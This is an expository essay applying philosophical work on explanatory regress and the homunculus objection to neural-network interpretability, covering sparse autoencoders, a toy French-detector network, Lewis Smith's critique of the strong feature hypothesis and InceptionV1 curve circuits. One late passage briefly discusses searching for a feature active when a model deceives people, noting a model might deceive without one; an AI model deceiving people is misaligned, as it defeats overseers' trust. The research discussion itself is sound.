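# Vicious and Benign Explanatory Regress in Interpretability

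## Features, circuits and the turtle regress

Interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining its internals. A typical explanation cites an internal part. For example, a language model replied in French because a part of it that responds to French text was active. If the explanation for that activity is another part that responds to French, then the second part's activity needs explaining too. A chain like this, in which whatever explains one thing needs the same kind of explanation itself, is an explanatory regress. A regress is vicious if it never explains the thing in question, because each step assumes it, and benign if it does the explanation no harm. Most philosophical work on regress concerns other matters, such as why objects exist or what justifies a belief, and few interpretability papers discuss regress by name.

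### What researchers find inside a network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. In an image model, the input numbers are the brightness values of the pixels. In a language model, the input is text, which software cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts into numbers. The network works in layers. Each layer takes in numbers from earlier layers, multiplies them by numbers called weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple function to the sums. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough, and after that they stay the same for every input. The numbers a layer produces are its activations, which change with the input. One run from input to output is a forward pass.

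A feature is a property that the network represents internally, usually as a direction in the space of its activations. If a layer has 1,000 activations, each input produces a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, and one direction in that space might correspond to "this text is French". To measure how active the feature is, a researcher multiplies each activation by the matching entry of the direction and adds up the products. A single neuron corresponds to a direction along one axis, but neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for other directions. A circuit is a set of features or components, with the connections between them, that carries out a computation.

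A common tool for finding the directions is a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In symbols, a list of activations x becomes

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where each d is a direction in the dictionary, each f is the strength of that feature on the current input, b is a constant, and nearly all the f's are zero. The sum almost never matches x exactly. The mismatch belongs to the remainder, the share of the network's computation that an explanation leaves out. The dictionary also comes without names: a person, or another model, has to look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and think up a label such as "French text".

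A feature that is active whenever the text is French might still have no effect on the output. Researchers test this with causal interventions, in which they change activations during a forward pass and see what changes in the output. They can set a feature to zero (ablation), replace its value with one from a run on different text (patching), or add more of its direction (steering). If zeroing the French feature makes the model switch to English, the feature was a cause of the French reply. This is good evidence for one link in a causal chain, but it doesn't explain why the feature was active, so an intervention alone cannot show whether the regress is vicious or benign.

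### Turtles

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* defines an infinite regress as a series with a first member and no last, in which each member leads to the next. Explanatory regresses usually come from a rule of this form:

X is F because X stands in relation R to Y, and Y is F.

X and Y are things, F is the property to be explained, and R is the explanatory relation. If the rule holds for everything that is F and never leads back to something already in the series, then one thing that is F starts an endless series.

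The standard illustration is a world that rests on turtles. The earth stays up because it rests on a giant turtle, which stays up because it rests on another turtle, and so on without end. Here F is "stays up" and R is "rests on". Each thing in the column has an explanation, since the earth stays up because of turtle 1, turtle 1 because of turtle 2, and turtle 5,000 because of turtle 5,001. But none of this explains why anything in the column stays up at all, because every available answer cites a turtle that is already staying up, and going further down only adds more of them.

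The turtle regress illustrates the difference between two kinds of explanation that are easy to confuse. A local explanation is an account of why one particular thing has a property, while a global explanation is an account of why anything has it at all. Ricki Bliss, a metaphysician whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that the same regress can be benign for someone seeking local explanations and vicious for someone seeking a global one. Bliss's example is existence. A person exists because of their parents and vital organs, those exist because of other things, and each step is a good explanation. But if the question is how anything comes to exist, every step invokes another thing whose existence needs explaining.

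Fu (2024), in *The Regress of Necessity and Its Structure*, argues that the turtles do not explain even locally why the earth stays up, because every level has the same unexplained property of not falling. Fu borrows the philosopher Michael Huemer's point that an infinite column of turtles could all be falling together. Graham Priest gives a cleaner example of the same structure, an endless row of objects in which each becomes active only if its predecessor makes it active. The objects are either all active or all passive, and nothing in the row determines which. Priest still thinks that each active object is well explained by its active predecessor.

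So Fu and Priest agree about what an endless chain leaves open, but disagree about whether its members still count as explained. It is probably safest to read a local explanation as conditional: if turtle 1 stays up, so does the earth. This is informative because it rules out, for example, the earth hanging from ropes. But it gives someone who doubts that turtle 1 stays up no new reason to think that the earth does.

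Some philosophers think endless dependence is a worse problem than incomplete explanation. Leibniz held that if every object got its reality from its parts, and those parts from further parts without end, nothing would be real. More recently, Jonathan Schaffer wrote that being would be "infinitely deferred, never achieved". *Turtles all the way down* (Cameron, 2008) finds the arguments for this intuition weak. One wrongly assumes that things lower in the chain must come earlier in time. Another is based on the premise that something must ground the chain as a whole, but a defender of endless chains can reply that another endless chain does so.

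Only a preference for unity survived. If there is a foundation, one collection of things explains everything that depends on it. In an endless chain, each member has its own explanation, but nothing explains all of them together. Cameron concluded that we have reason to think that chains of dependence do end, but no reason to think that they must. In *Chains of Being*, Cameron (2022) went further and defended both infinite and circular chains. This defence relies on separating dependence from explanation, so that a thing might depend on others without end and have no explanation. Simsek (2023), in *Determination Relations and Metaphysical Explanations*, faults Cameron's argument for the separation but thinks there is a better one. Neural networks are an everyday example of it, since the weights and the input determine every activation whether or not anybody can explain it.

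### Borrowed sugar

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anne needs sugar and borrows a bag from Breanna, who had borrowed it from Craig, who had borrowed it from Devi. A finite chain of borrowers poses no problem, however long it is, because Anne's sugar came from the person at the end, who is now a bag short. If the chain never ends, Anne has gained a bag that nobody has lost, so the sugar has come from nowhere even though each loan makes sense.

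Each lender must already have what they pass on. Bob Hale, who worked on the philosophy of necessary truth, called explanations with this structure transmissive, because the explaining item passes on the property in question and so must already have it. *Essence and Explanation* (Casullo 2020) sets out Hale's account. A transmissive explanation of why B is necessary is that A is necessary and B follows from A. Such explanations can't account for necessity in general, however many are given, because each one brings in another necessity.

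In a non-transmissive explanation, the explaining item may well have the property being explained, but the explanation doesn't depend on its having that property. Hale's example is the necessary truth that a conjunction ("A and B") is true only if both its parts are true. Hale proposed that this is necessary because conjunction just is the function that yields a truth when both parts are true and not otherwise. This fact about conjunction may also be necessary, but Hale's explanation relies only on its being true.

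Casullo objects that, by Hale's own standards, the explanation is adequate only if the fact about conjunction is itself necessary, which leaves a necessity unexplained. Carlos Romero suspects that explanations of this sort tacitly assume the necessity of their starting point. The distinction may work better outside debates about necessity. Peter Klein, who defends endless chains of reasons for beliefs, holds that one belief can be a reason for another by making it more probable. On his view, every reason has a further reason behind it, but the support it gives does not come from that further reason. If that is right, even an endless chain can explain why there are justified beliefs at all. Fu disagrees here too, and thinks that the chain still fails to show where justification comes from.

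A transmissive explanation can be true and useful. In a finite row of borrowers, for example, it helps to know that Anne got the sugar from Breanna. But that leaves open where Breanna got it, and finding the sugar's origin requires following the chain of borrowers to its end.

### Too many turtles and a shortage of barbarians

Daniel Nolan (2001), in *What's Wrong with Infinite Regresses?*, argued that vicious regresses go wrong for several different reasons, and that some are vicious only because they are extravagant. The turtles are an example. A theory with two turtles is stranger than a theory with one, a theory with seven million is stranger still, and the infinite column is the limit of the series. The column need not involve a contradiction, but it contains far more turtles than anyone has reason to believe in. David Lewis would have objected that adding more things of a kind the theory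 already contains does not make the theory worse. But if Nolan is right, deciding whether a regress is vicious sometimes requires weighing what a theory postulates against what it gains.

Nolan's *Infinite Barbarians* gives a case closer to neural networks. One plausible theory is that the Sarmatians crossed the Danube into the Roman Empire because Goths and other tribes were pushing them from behind. Later the Goths moved because the Huns were pushing them, and perhaps someone was pushing the Huns. It would be silly to continue this forever, with infinitely many tribes stretching across Asia, because we know that the steppe and the number of tribes are finite. Nolan calls this a "known finite domain". The step from Sarmatians to Goths is still respectable history.

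The barbarian example counts against a popular diagnosis of vicious regress. John Passmore suggested that philosophical regresses fail because the explanation has the same form as the thing it explains, and Bliss developed the idea, placing the fault at the first step. But explaining one tribe's movement by another's looks like a clear case of sameness of form, and it is a good explanation. (If the forms do differ, then this is a vicious regress that the diagnosis doesn't cover.) Oliver Black had earlier made a similar objection with the example that a child has blue eyes because the parents do.

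Bliss also argued that appealing to a finite domain begs the question, because the dispute is about whether the series can be infinite. Nolan replies that this matters only in a debate with someone who believes the series is infinite. The objection hardly matters for a neural network, because anyone with access to the network can count its layers.

### Ways to respond to a regress

There are broadly three responses to the regress. Foundationalists end the chain with things that are F but don't get that property from another F thing. Coherentists reject the linear chain and explain the property by how a whole system fits together. Laurence BonJour, for instance, held that justification belongs primarily to systems of belief, and to single beliefs only as members of such a system. Infinitists accept that the chain goes on forever.

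Accepting the regress is sometimes plainly right. Under Peano's axioms, every number has a successor, zero is not the successor of any number, and no two numbers share a successor. Zero must therefore be followed by one, one by two, and so on without end. Few people object, because there was never a reason to think that the numbers run out. Strictly, "benign" therefore covers harmless endless regresses like this one as well as chains that end. Chains that end are much more common in interpretability.

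Foundations are therefore the natural response in that case, provided the chain of explanations ends at a grounded component. A grounded component is one where the chain can stop without assuming what was in question, such as an input token, a pixel, or a simple operation on known weights.

Coherence has a more limited use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to an exchange rate. A dollar is worth 0.7 pounds, and so a pound is worth about 1.43 dollars. Both statements are informative, though neither currency gets its value from the other. Similarly, a map of which features tend to be active together shows how the features relate to one another, but not where any of them comes from.

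### A French detector with two words

A toy network makes the contrast concrete. Let the input have one entry for each word in a small vocabulary, set to 1 if the word occurs in the sentence and 0 if it does not. The first layer contains an article feature a, with a weight of 1 on the entry for "le" and 0 on everything else, so a is 1 exactly when the sentence contains "le". It also contains a verb feature v, which does the same for "est" ("is"). The second layer contains the French feature

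f = ReLU(a + v − 1)

where ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Four sentences cover all the cases:

| Sentence | a | v | a + v − 1 | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| le chat est noir ("the cat is black") | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| le chat dort ("the cat is sleeping") | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| il est tard ("it is late") | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| the cat is black | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

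For "le chat est noir", f is on because a and v are both 1, and 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. In turn, a is on because the sentence contains the word "le", and the chain of explanation stops there, at a token. Setting a to 0 by hand while leaving v at 1 reduces f to ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0, which agrees with the formula.

Neither a nor v detects French. Each responds to one word, and the limited response to French comes from how the second layer combines them. The explanation is therefore non-transmissive with respect to detecting French.

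That qualification matters because the verdict depends on which property F is. If F is instead "is an active feature", the explanation does pass F along, since one active feature is on because two others are. This is the same pattern as in the barbarian case, and it is harmless for the same reason, since there are only two steps to the input.

Suppose the network has an extra middle layer with a feature g = ReLU(a + v − 1), and the last layer merely copies it, f = ReLU(g). Then the statement "f is on because an earlier French feature is on" is true. It also passes a causal test, because setting g to 0 sets f to 0. The statement is adequate as a local explanation of f, but it doesn't yet explain how the network gets from words to French, which happens in the step a + v − 1.

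Following the chain to the words also shows that f is a poor detector of French, which the short answer leaves out. "Il est tard" is French, but f is 0. The English sentence "le monde starts its briefing at 9 am est", written in lower case and ending with the American time zone, contains both words, so f is 1. Someone who knows the formula can predict both mistakes. Knowing only that f copies an earlier "French feature" means accepting that label without knowing where it is wrong.

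### Why the chain must end, and why that is not enough

A chain that traces each activation back to its causes cannot be infinite within one forward pass. If the layers are numbered with the input as layer 0, an activation in layer n depends only on the weights and on values from layers below n, so each step back lowers the layer number by at least one. A chain that starts in layer 40 reaches the input in at most 40 steps, and the input has no activations behind it. A language model runs a new forward pass for each token it writes, and the tokens already written become part of its input, so a chain can lead from a token back into an earlier pass. Such a chain is still finite, because the number of tokens is finite.

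However, this guarantee holds for every activation in every network, including the ones that nobody understands, so it cannot be what makes a particular explanation good. Anne may know for certain that the row of borrowers is finite and still have no idea who bought the sugar. Similarly, a researcher who stops at g knows that the chain behind g ends, but not how it ends.

Tracing f all the way back to the input is not enough by itself either. One could list every multiplication and addition that leads from the input to f. In the toy network, that list explains f because it is only three lines long. In a model with billions of weights, the list would be just as complete, but no one could learn from it how the model recognises French. The steps have to be simple enough to follow, and each has to explain part of that recognition.

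Some questions can't be answered by tracing activations back through the layers, so the number of layers doesn't limit how far back they go. One is why the weight from a to f equals 1, which is explained by training and not by any activation in the forward pass. Another is whether g deserves the label "French". If another language model wrote the label, the same doubts can arise about what that model was responding to. An explanation can also implicitly rely on a homunculus, an inner reader for whom the feature means French.

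## The inner observer objection, from cognitive science to learned features

The problem of the inner reader long predates the search for features in neural networks. Theories of the human mind repeatedly explained one intelligent act by another. Philosophers and psychologists worked out why this fails and what to do about it, and much of their answer also applies to networks.

### Thinking before thinking

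The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the regress its classic form in a 1945 lecture, published as *Knowing How and Knowing That* (Ryle, 1946). He attacked the doctrine that people act intelligently only when they first consider a rule for acting well. On this view, a chess player finds a good move because a good maxim came to mind first. But people can also think of maxims well or badly. A player may pick the wrong one, or remember the right one too late. Considering a maxim intelligently would then require considering an earlier one, and so on, so no intelligent act could ever begin. Ryle compared this to borrowing money in a world where nobody has any. As in the sugar problem, each act gets its intelligence from an earlier act that must already have it.

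A second regress starts once the player has thought of the right maxim, because something still has to turn the maxim into a move. A further rule about how to apply the maxim doesn't help, since the player has to apply that rule too. Ryle illustrated this with a puzzle from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds a premise saying that if the other premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too but still can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher could add premises forever without helping, because the pupil lacks the ability to draw an inference, which no premise can supply.

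Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is different from knowing a set of truths. A weak chess player could learn every maxim from a strong one, recite them all, and still keep losing. Playing intelligently is one activity done in a certain way, and it needs no extra inner act.

Ryle's argument allows that people sometimes plan, and only rules out planning as the general source of intelligence. It doesn't explain what happens inside a good player but not a bad one, which is what psychologists wanted to know.

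### The little man at the screen

Theories of perception can run into the same kind of regress. Suppose that the eyes send signals to the brain, the brain assembles a picture, and a person sees because a homunculus, a little man in the head, looks at the picture. Lancaster University's *Homunculus problem* quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's objection that if the little man has the full powers of human vision, someone still has to explain how he sees. Nizami (2017), in *Reductionism ad absurdum*, argues that the little man must tell signals apart and remember earlier ones, so he needs a brain, and by the same reasoning that brain needs a little man of its own.

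A theory can rely on a homunculus, a little man inside the head, without mentioning one, even though hardly anyone believes in such a thing. The computer scientist Allen Newell complained in 1980 that many psychological models simply renamed the homunculus the "executive". A theory has this problem if one box in its diagram performs the whole process that the theory was supposed to explain.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a limited defense of the little man. In *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (1968), he imagined a little man who keeps a library in the head. When someone wants to tie their shoes, the little man takes down the book on shoe-tying and reads an instruction, such as to take the left end of the lace in the left hand. He then pushes the button with that label, and wheels and levers move the hand. Where one button seems to do too much, Fodor has the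 little man call a foreman in charge of grasping shoelaces, who supervises workers with narrower jobs, such as searching for traces of shoelace or bending the fingers.

Fodor thought the instructions did some explaining, because they divide shoe-tying into steps, even though the account looks like a parody of an explanation. The little man himself explains nothing. Fodor called him a "representative pro tem" for faculties that nobody had yet specified, and said that no correct theory of those faculties was available. Using him as a placeholder seems reasonable, as long as everyone remembers that the faculties still need to be explained.

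### Dividing the clever part

The psychologist Fred Attneave had already explained in 1961 how a theory can posit a homunculus without an infinite regress. As Nizami reports, Attneave held that a regress arises only if the homunculus has to do everything. If some of the work happens outside the homunculus, it has less to do than the whole person. There could even be a second homunculus inside the first and a third inside the second, provided each lacks some of the functions of the one around it. The series then ends after finitely many steps because no functions are left.

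Dennett turned this into a procedure in the book *Brainstorms* (1978), in a passage that Dennett (2008), in *Competition in the brain*, quotes and still largely endorses. It describes how a programmer of that period might build a computer that understands questions in English:

1. Describe the whole task in terms that apply to a mind, such as "understands questions".
2. Divide it among subsystems, which may still have mental descriptions: one evaluates, another remembers, a third oversees.
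3. Divide each subsystem into smaller ones that are less clever.
4. Stop when the remaining jobs are so simple, like adding or picking the larger of two numbers, that a machine could do them.

At that point the theory has discharged its homunculi, meaning that simpler parts together do the work of every part it described as clever. The third step is crucial because if the parts were smaller but just as clever, the division could go on forever without explaining the cleverness.

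Picking the larger of two numbers really does need no intelligence. With the ReLU function from the French detector, the larger of a and b is

b + ReLU(a − b)

If a is 3 and b is 7, this gives 7 + 0 = 7. If a is 4 and b is 1, it gives 1 + 3 = 4. If a chess program has scored four possible moves 3, 7, 4 and 1, two comparisons reduce the scores to 7 and 4, and a third gives 7. This discharges the part of the program that finds the best score, but not the part that assigned the scores, where most of the skill at chess probably lies. A partial discharge like this can look more complete than it is because every step shown is simple.

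Nizami thinks that Attneave and Dennett both fail. One objection is that a homunculus, by definition, has the same abilities as its host, so a series of ever stupider ones merely changes the definition. This seems right about the word, but it doesn't damage the method, because the aim was always to replace the full-size homunculus with something else. Nizami also objects that neurons do not sit inside other neurons, but Dennett's boxes within boxes represent a division of labour, in the way that a department is part of a company. A third objection is harder to dismiss. Even a part that only answers yes or no makes a decision, and deciding is something whole people do. Philosophers of mind still dispute whether meaning and purpose can come from parts that have neither. A researcher studying a neural network can usually leave that dispute aside and ask only how the network computes its output.

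### Clever parts that do explain

The method suggests that we should never explain an ability by a part that has the same ability. In *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (1982) thought this rule too strict and took two counterexamples from Richard Rorty. The planets might revolve because the parts of their atoms do, and an animal might digest its food because it carries a parasite that can. The first is doubtful physics, but the second works. Someone who wondered how the animal copes with this food learns something from hearing about the parasite, even though digestion is being explained by digestion.

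Sober applied the point to minds. If surgeons opened a skull and found a panel of intelligent little men connected to the eyes and muscles, the discovery would explain a great deal about how that person avoids walking into walls. Sober pointed out that the homunculus has a different fault from the "dormitive virtue" that Molière's doctor uses to explain how a sleeping potion works, though people sometimes compare the two. The doctor's explanation is true but gives almost no information, whereas the homunculus explanation would be informative and fails only because the little men don't exist.

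A neural network may well contain the clever part. A language model can have a feature that responds to French and causes a French reply, so Sober's defence is more useful for neural networks than for human brains.

Sober explains the problem by distinguishing events from kinds. A little man could explain why someone sees this page now, but not what seeing is, because the little man's own seeing would need the same explanation. Likewise, the parasite could explain why this meal is digested, but not what digestion is. This distinction is close to the one between local and global explanation, except that Sober wanted to know what the property consists in rather than why anything has it.

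In *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, the philosopher Carrie Figdor goes further than Sober. Figdor identifies three conditions in the standard view: the parts must have different abilities from the whole, those abilities must be simpler, and the division must continue until no mental ability is left. Figdor argues that scientists routinely break the first two without harm. For example, a piano string vibrates partly because its molecules vibrate. In 1981 Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto proposed a model of learning in which an animal predicts rewards, and suggested that groups of neurons inside the animal might do the same. Twenty years later, Roland Suri and Wolfram Schultz used the model to simulate real patterns of neural activity.

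Nobody finds it mysterious that both planets and ballerinas rotate. Figdor says this is because people already know roughly what rotating is, and physics has equations for determining whether something is rotating. Figdor thinks psychology is starting to meet the same standard, and cites the drift-diffusion model of choices between two options, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches the threshold for one of them. If such equations make clear what a decision is, it does no harm to say that a person decides partly because some of their neurons do.

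But Figdor concedes that explaining an ability by attributing the same ability to a part is incomplete until someone explains the ability itself. So the disagreement with Dennett is narrower than the title suggests. Both want the ability explained, but Dennett expects the explanation to come from dividing the ability up, while Figdor thinks a good mathematical model can provide it at any level.

### How far down to go

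Dennett (1989) later raised a different kind of doubt in *Mother Nature versus the Walking Encyclopedia*, taking up Douglas Hofstadter's criticism that the pyramid of homunculi is too tidy. It resembles a university in which the provost appoints deans and the deans appoint department chairs, with every job planned in advance and nobody idle. Evolution and learning instead use whatever is available and leave many parts with no clear job.

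Dennett's example was an early kind of neural network. One unit might be on whenever the subject is dogs and another whenever it is cats, while the remaining units match no nameable category. The network can lose the dog unit and still recognise dogs nearly as well, so it would be misleading to call that unit the dog symbol. If one keeps the named units and disables the "noisy" ones, the network stops working, so the noisy units were also contributing. Dividing an ability into named jobs ends the regress, but the network may not divide its work the same way, in which case the named parts leave much of the ability unexplained.

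By 2008 Dennett had also decided that the original account, which treated a neuron as a simple machine like an adder in a computer, stopped the regress "at least one step too early". Dennett thought instead that neurons are more like small organisms that compete with one another for energy, raw materials and influence, and that this competition affects how emotions control behaviour. This added a level to the bottom of the pyramid without making it infinite. Units in an artificial network don't need to obtain energy or raw materials, so the 2008 correction probably doesn't apply to them, although the dog unit clearly does.

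In 2000, the philosophers of science Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver gave a practical answer to how far down an explanation should go. They described a mechanism as a set of entities and activities, organised so that together they regularly produce some change. An explanation shows how the parts produce the change, and one can then ask how each part works. In practice, researchers in every field stop at components they accept as basic. Machamer, Darden and Craver called this bottoming out, and stressed that the stopping point is relative to the field's interests. A neurobiologist who explains how a nerve cell fires will usually stop at molecules and ions. A physicist may want to know more about the ions, but the neurobiologist can explain the firing without that knowledge.

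By the same reasoning, someone explaining a language model can stop at grounded components and leave transistors to engineers. But not every stopping point is acceptable. A field can take ions for granted because ions don't fire like nerve cells. Whatever the field's interests are, an explanation of how a model recognises French can't stop at a part that recognises French.

### The Arabic feature

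In 2024 Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, applied the homunculus objection to learned features. He was criticizing what he called the strong feature hypothesis, which combines two assumptions. The first is that a network represents everything it computes with as directions in its activations. The second, monosemanticity, is that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand on its own. If both hold, a long enough list of features completely describes the network.

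Smith accepted the much weaker claim that networks represent some properties as directions, and thought there was considerable evidence for it. He doubted that many researchers would defend the strong version if asked directly, but some of their plans seemed to require it, especially the proposal to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one for danger.

The regress arises when someone uses such a feature to explain how a network does something. Suppose someone asks how a network recognises Arabic and is told that it has an Arabic feature. Smith granted that we learn something from this about the format in which the network holds the information. But it defers the question of how the network works the information out. The feature might only check for tokens in the Arabic alphabet, or it might also respond to grammar, which would be much harder to explain mechanically.

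These possibilities would lead to different mistakes. A feature that only checks the alphabet would probably also respond to Persian and Urdu, which use versions of the same script, and would miss Arabic typed in Latin letters. A feature that responds to grammar might get both cases right. As with the toy French detector, the label alone doesn't show which mistakes to expect. We can also meet Figdor's two conditions without knowing how the feature detects Arabic. We know what Arabic is, and we can test the feature on labelled texts to confirm that it detects Arabic.

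Smith's chess example has the same structure. One might explain how a player chooses a move by saying that the player chooses it on an inner chessboard. Smith expected to find something like an inner board, but choosing a move on it is more or less the same problem as choosing one on the real board.

The "more or less" matters because an inner board can be part of a real explanation. If a program receives a game as a list of moves, it has to work out where every piece now stands, and a researcher who shows how it does this has explained part of its play. The inner board therefore provides an explanation of how the program tracks the pieces, but postpones the explanation of how it chooses a move.

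### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Smith concluded that such chains must end in something other than a representation of the same kind. He took his proposed ending from Dennett, who had distinguished three ways a system can represent something. *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) explains them as follows. An explicit representation is physically stored in the system, which can interpret and use it. An implicit representation follows logically from explicit ones. For example, a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "all donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. A tacit representation is whatever gives the system an ability but is never consulted by the system.

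Dennett's example of the third is a pocket calculator. It gives 4 for 2 + 2 without looking up a rule that 2 + 2 = 4. Suppose it adds in binary, where 2 is 10. In the right-hand column, 0 and 0 give 0. In the next column, 1 and 1 give 0 and carry 1. The carried 1 goes into the third column, so the result is 100, which is 4 in binary. Each column needs only a few switches, and no switch contains a fact about arithmetic. The calculator never reads a rule, so it needs no inner reader and the regress does not start.

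Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, shows how this could work in chess. Dennett had heard a programmer say that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early", though nothing in the program stated that aim. Cummins supposes that the program considers its least valuable pieces first, and moves on to more valuable ones only if it finds no acceptable move. Its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, so it keeps rejecting moves by the less valuable pieces and brings its queen out too soon. This explains the habit completely, and a search for a "queen out early" feature would find nothing.

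Cummins also distinguishes representing a rule from executing it. A stored rule does nothing until something applies it, which leads to Ryle's second regress. A system that simply executes a rule doesn't need another rule to do so, just as a rubber band doesn't need instructions to stretch.

The idea of tacit representation is easy to misuse. Ryle had already complained about philosophers who say that an untaught but capable reasoner knows the rules of logic "implicitly", which saves their theory without explaining the ability. Saying only that a network "tacitly represents how knights move" has the same flaw, and comes close to saying that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". The calculator example is a good explanation because one can follow the carries. Tacit representation shows how a regress could end, but someone still has to find the mechanism in each case.

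For a large system, that may be difficult. Smith's example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, which combines a neural network with a search through continuations. The network estimates how good a position is, and some reasons for a move can be found there. But if AlphaZero prefers move A to move B because a search 200 moves deep found better positions after A, Smith argued that this reason may not be written down anywhere in the program, except as the whole search. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights, and meant the example only to show that such reasons can exist.

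### What remains of the strong hypothesis

Smith later reviewed the essay and thought it had been too cautious. He wrote that the recursion objection was "likely always fatal" to versions of the hypothesis that include monosemanticity. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. He thought a version that treats directions as the network's working parts, and leaves open what they mean, was more defensible, though he was still sceptical of it.

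"Fatal" is probably right for an account that only lists features and their meanings, but a defender could add the connections between them. Suppose the Arabic feature gets its input from features for letters and word endings, and these get theirs from tokens. That chain ends, and each step is simpler than the one it explains, which is all Dennett asked for. The regress alone would then no longer refute the strong hypothesis, though the hypothesis could still be false, since a network may compute some things in ways that no set of features captures.

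Smith would probably accept much of this reply, because he wanted researchers to put function first. In his view, a feature gets its meaning from what the network does with it, so a list of the inputs that activate it most strongly can mislead. While studying how small language models handle relative clauses, he found features that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but their strongest activations across the whole dataset suggested something more specific. A network might also use a counter to track repeated steps in a computation. Nobody could interpret the counter without knowing the procedure it belongs to, because it would not correspond to anything in the text.

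Despite this, Smith kept looking for features, which was a large part of his job. He thought sparse autoencoders were useful for exploration and debugging, as long as nobody took their features for the network's true variables. How much the regress matters in practice depends on what a researcher needs from the search. Finding a feature that is active when a model deceives people, and that changes this behaviour when altered, is valuable even before anyone knows how the model computes it. Failing to find such a feature proves much less, because a model might deceive people without having one. Many animals similarly behave as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, though nothing inside them represents that goal.

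## Curve detectors traced back to pixels

The clearest early example of a finite chain of features comes from InceptionV1, a network that Google researchers trained to classify photographs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of neurons in the network's fifth layer that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each responding most strongly to a different orientation. The paper also explains how the network builds these neurons from simpler ones. Without that account, saying that InceptionV1 recognises curves because it has curve detectors would be no better than explaining Arabic by an Arabic feature.

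### Edges, lines and curves

This kind of work seems circular at first. In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah pointed out that we can't understand a network without understanding its weights, and can't understand the weights without understanding the neurons they connect. We learn almost nothing from a weight of 0.8 between two unknown neurons. The first layer is the exception, because its inputs are the red, green and blue values of pixels, which we already understand. A researcher can start there and work upwards.

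InceptionV1 applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. Suppose a 3 × 3 grid has −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. If the pixels on the left are dark (0) and those on the right are bright (1), the weighted sum is 3. On an evenly lit patch, the left and right columns cancel and the sum is 0. This grid detects vertical edges, although no single pixel contains an edge. The network's own edge filters are more complex and cover many orientations.

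A line detector can then combine edge responses that lie in a row, and a curve detector can combine lines whose direction changes from one place to the next. As a toy version, let r be the response to a rising line on the left, h to a horizontal line in the middle, and d to a falling line on the right. Then

c = ReLU(r + h + d − 2)

is 1 on an arch, where all three are 1. A straight horizontal line gives only h = 1, so c is 0. Nothing in the formula detects curves except the combination.

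The learned version has more parts and an extra stage. Olah and colleagues found that the fifth-layer curve detectors get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the layer before. The weights from an early curve detector to a later one of similar orientation form a 5 × 5 grid, with the positive weights along an arc, so the later neuron is most active when short pieces of curve lie all along the arc, each pointing in the right direction. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights and reduce the activation.

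This step explains curves by curves, so it is transmissive. If the account stopped there, it would postpone the explanation, as the feature g did in the toy French detector. The step does explain an improvement. The fourth-layer neurons also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, and the fifth-layer neurons don't, probably partly because of the negative weights. The rest of the explanation comes from following the chain down through lines and edges to pixels.

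The weights for one orientation also look like a rotated copy of the weights for another, so someone who understands one curve detector has most of what they need to understand the others. In a 2021 call for research proposals, Olah estimated that such symmetries reduce how much there is to understand in the early layers of vision models by up to a factor of 50. The remaining weights form a long tail of smaller ones whose role the researchers did not understand.

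*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) uses the curve circuit as an example of a mechanism in the philosophers' sense. The explanation can end at pixels, because a pixel's brightness does not depend on any ability to detect curves.

### Do the neurons really detect curves?

The chain would be of little use if the neurons at the top responded to something other than curves. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested this with artificial curves of varying radius, orientation and colour. The most effective curves raised activations as much as 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference, and angles had a stronger effect the more rounded they were. When the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one neuron, that neuron's activation gradually fell and the activation of the neuron for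 the next orientation rose.

The results were less clear for ordinary photographs. Cammarata labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated a particular neuron. Strong activations went with clear curves, but the neuron was active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. When each case was weighted by activation strength, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total.

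Cammarata and colleagues attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. They visualised what had activated the neuron in the doubtful images, and often saw faint curves that the labeller had missed. They suggested that the neuron was better at finding curves than a person. They may well be right about the errors and noise, but they used the neuron to correct the labels that were supposed to test it. The drawn curves are stronger evidence, because they knew in advance where those curves were. Even so, barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations, which is not how people see curves.

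### Writing the weights by hand

None of these tests shows that the account of how the neurons work is complete. To test this, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues built their own curve detectors in *Curve Circuits* (2021). According to Olah's talk, a small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending with curve detectors. When shown the same drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations, the handmade neurons responded approximately like the learned ones.

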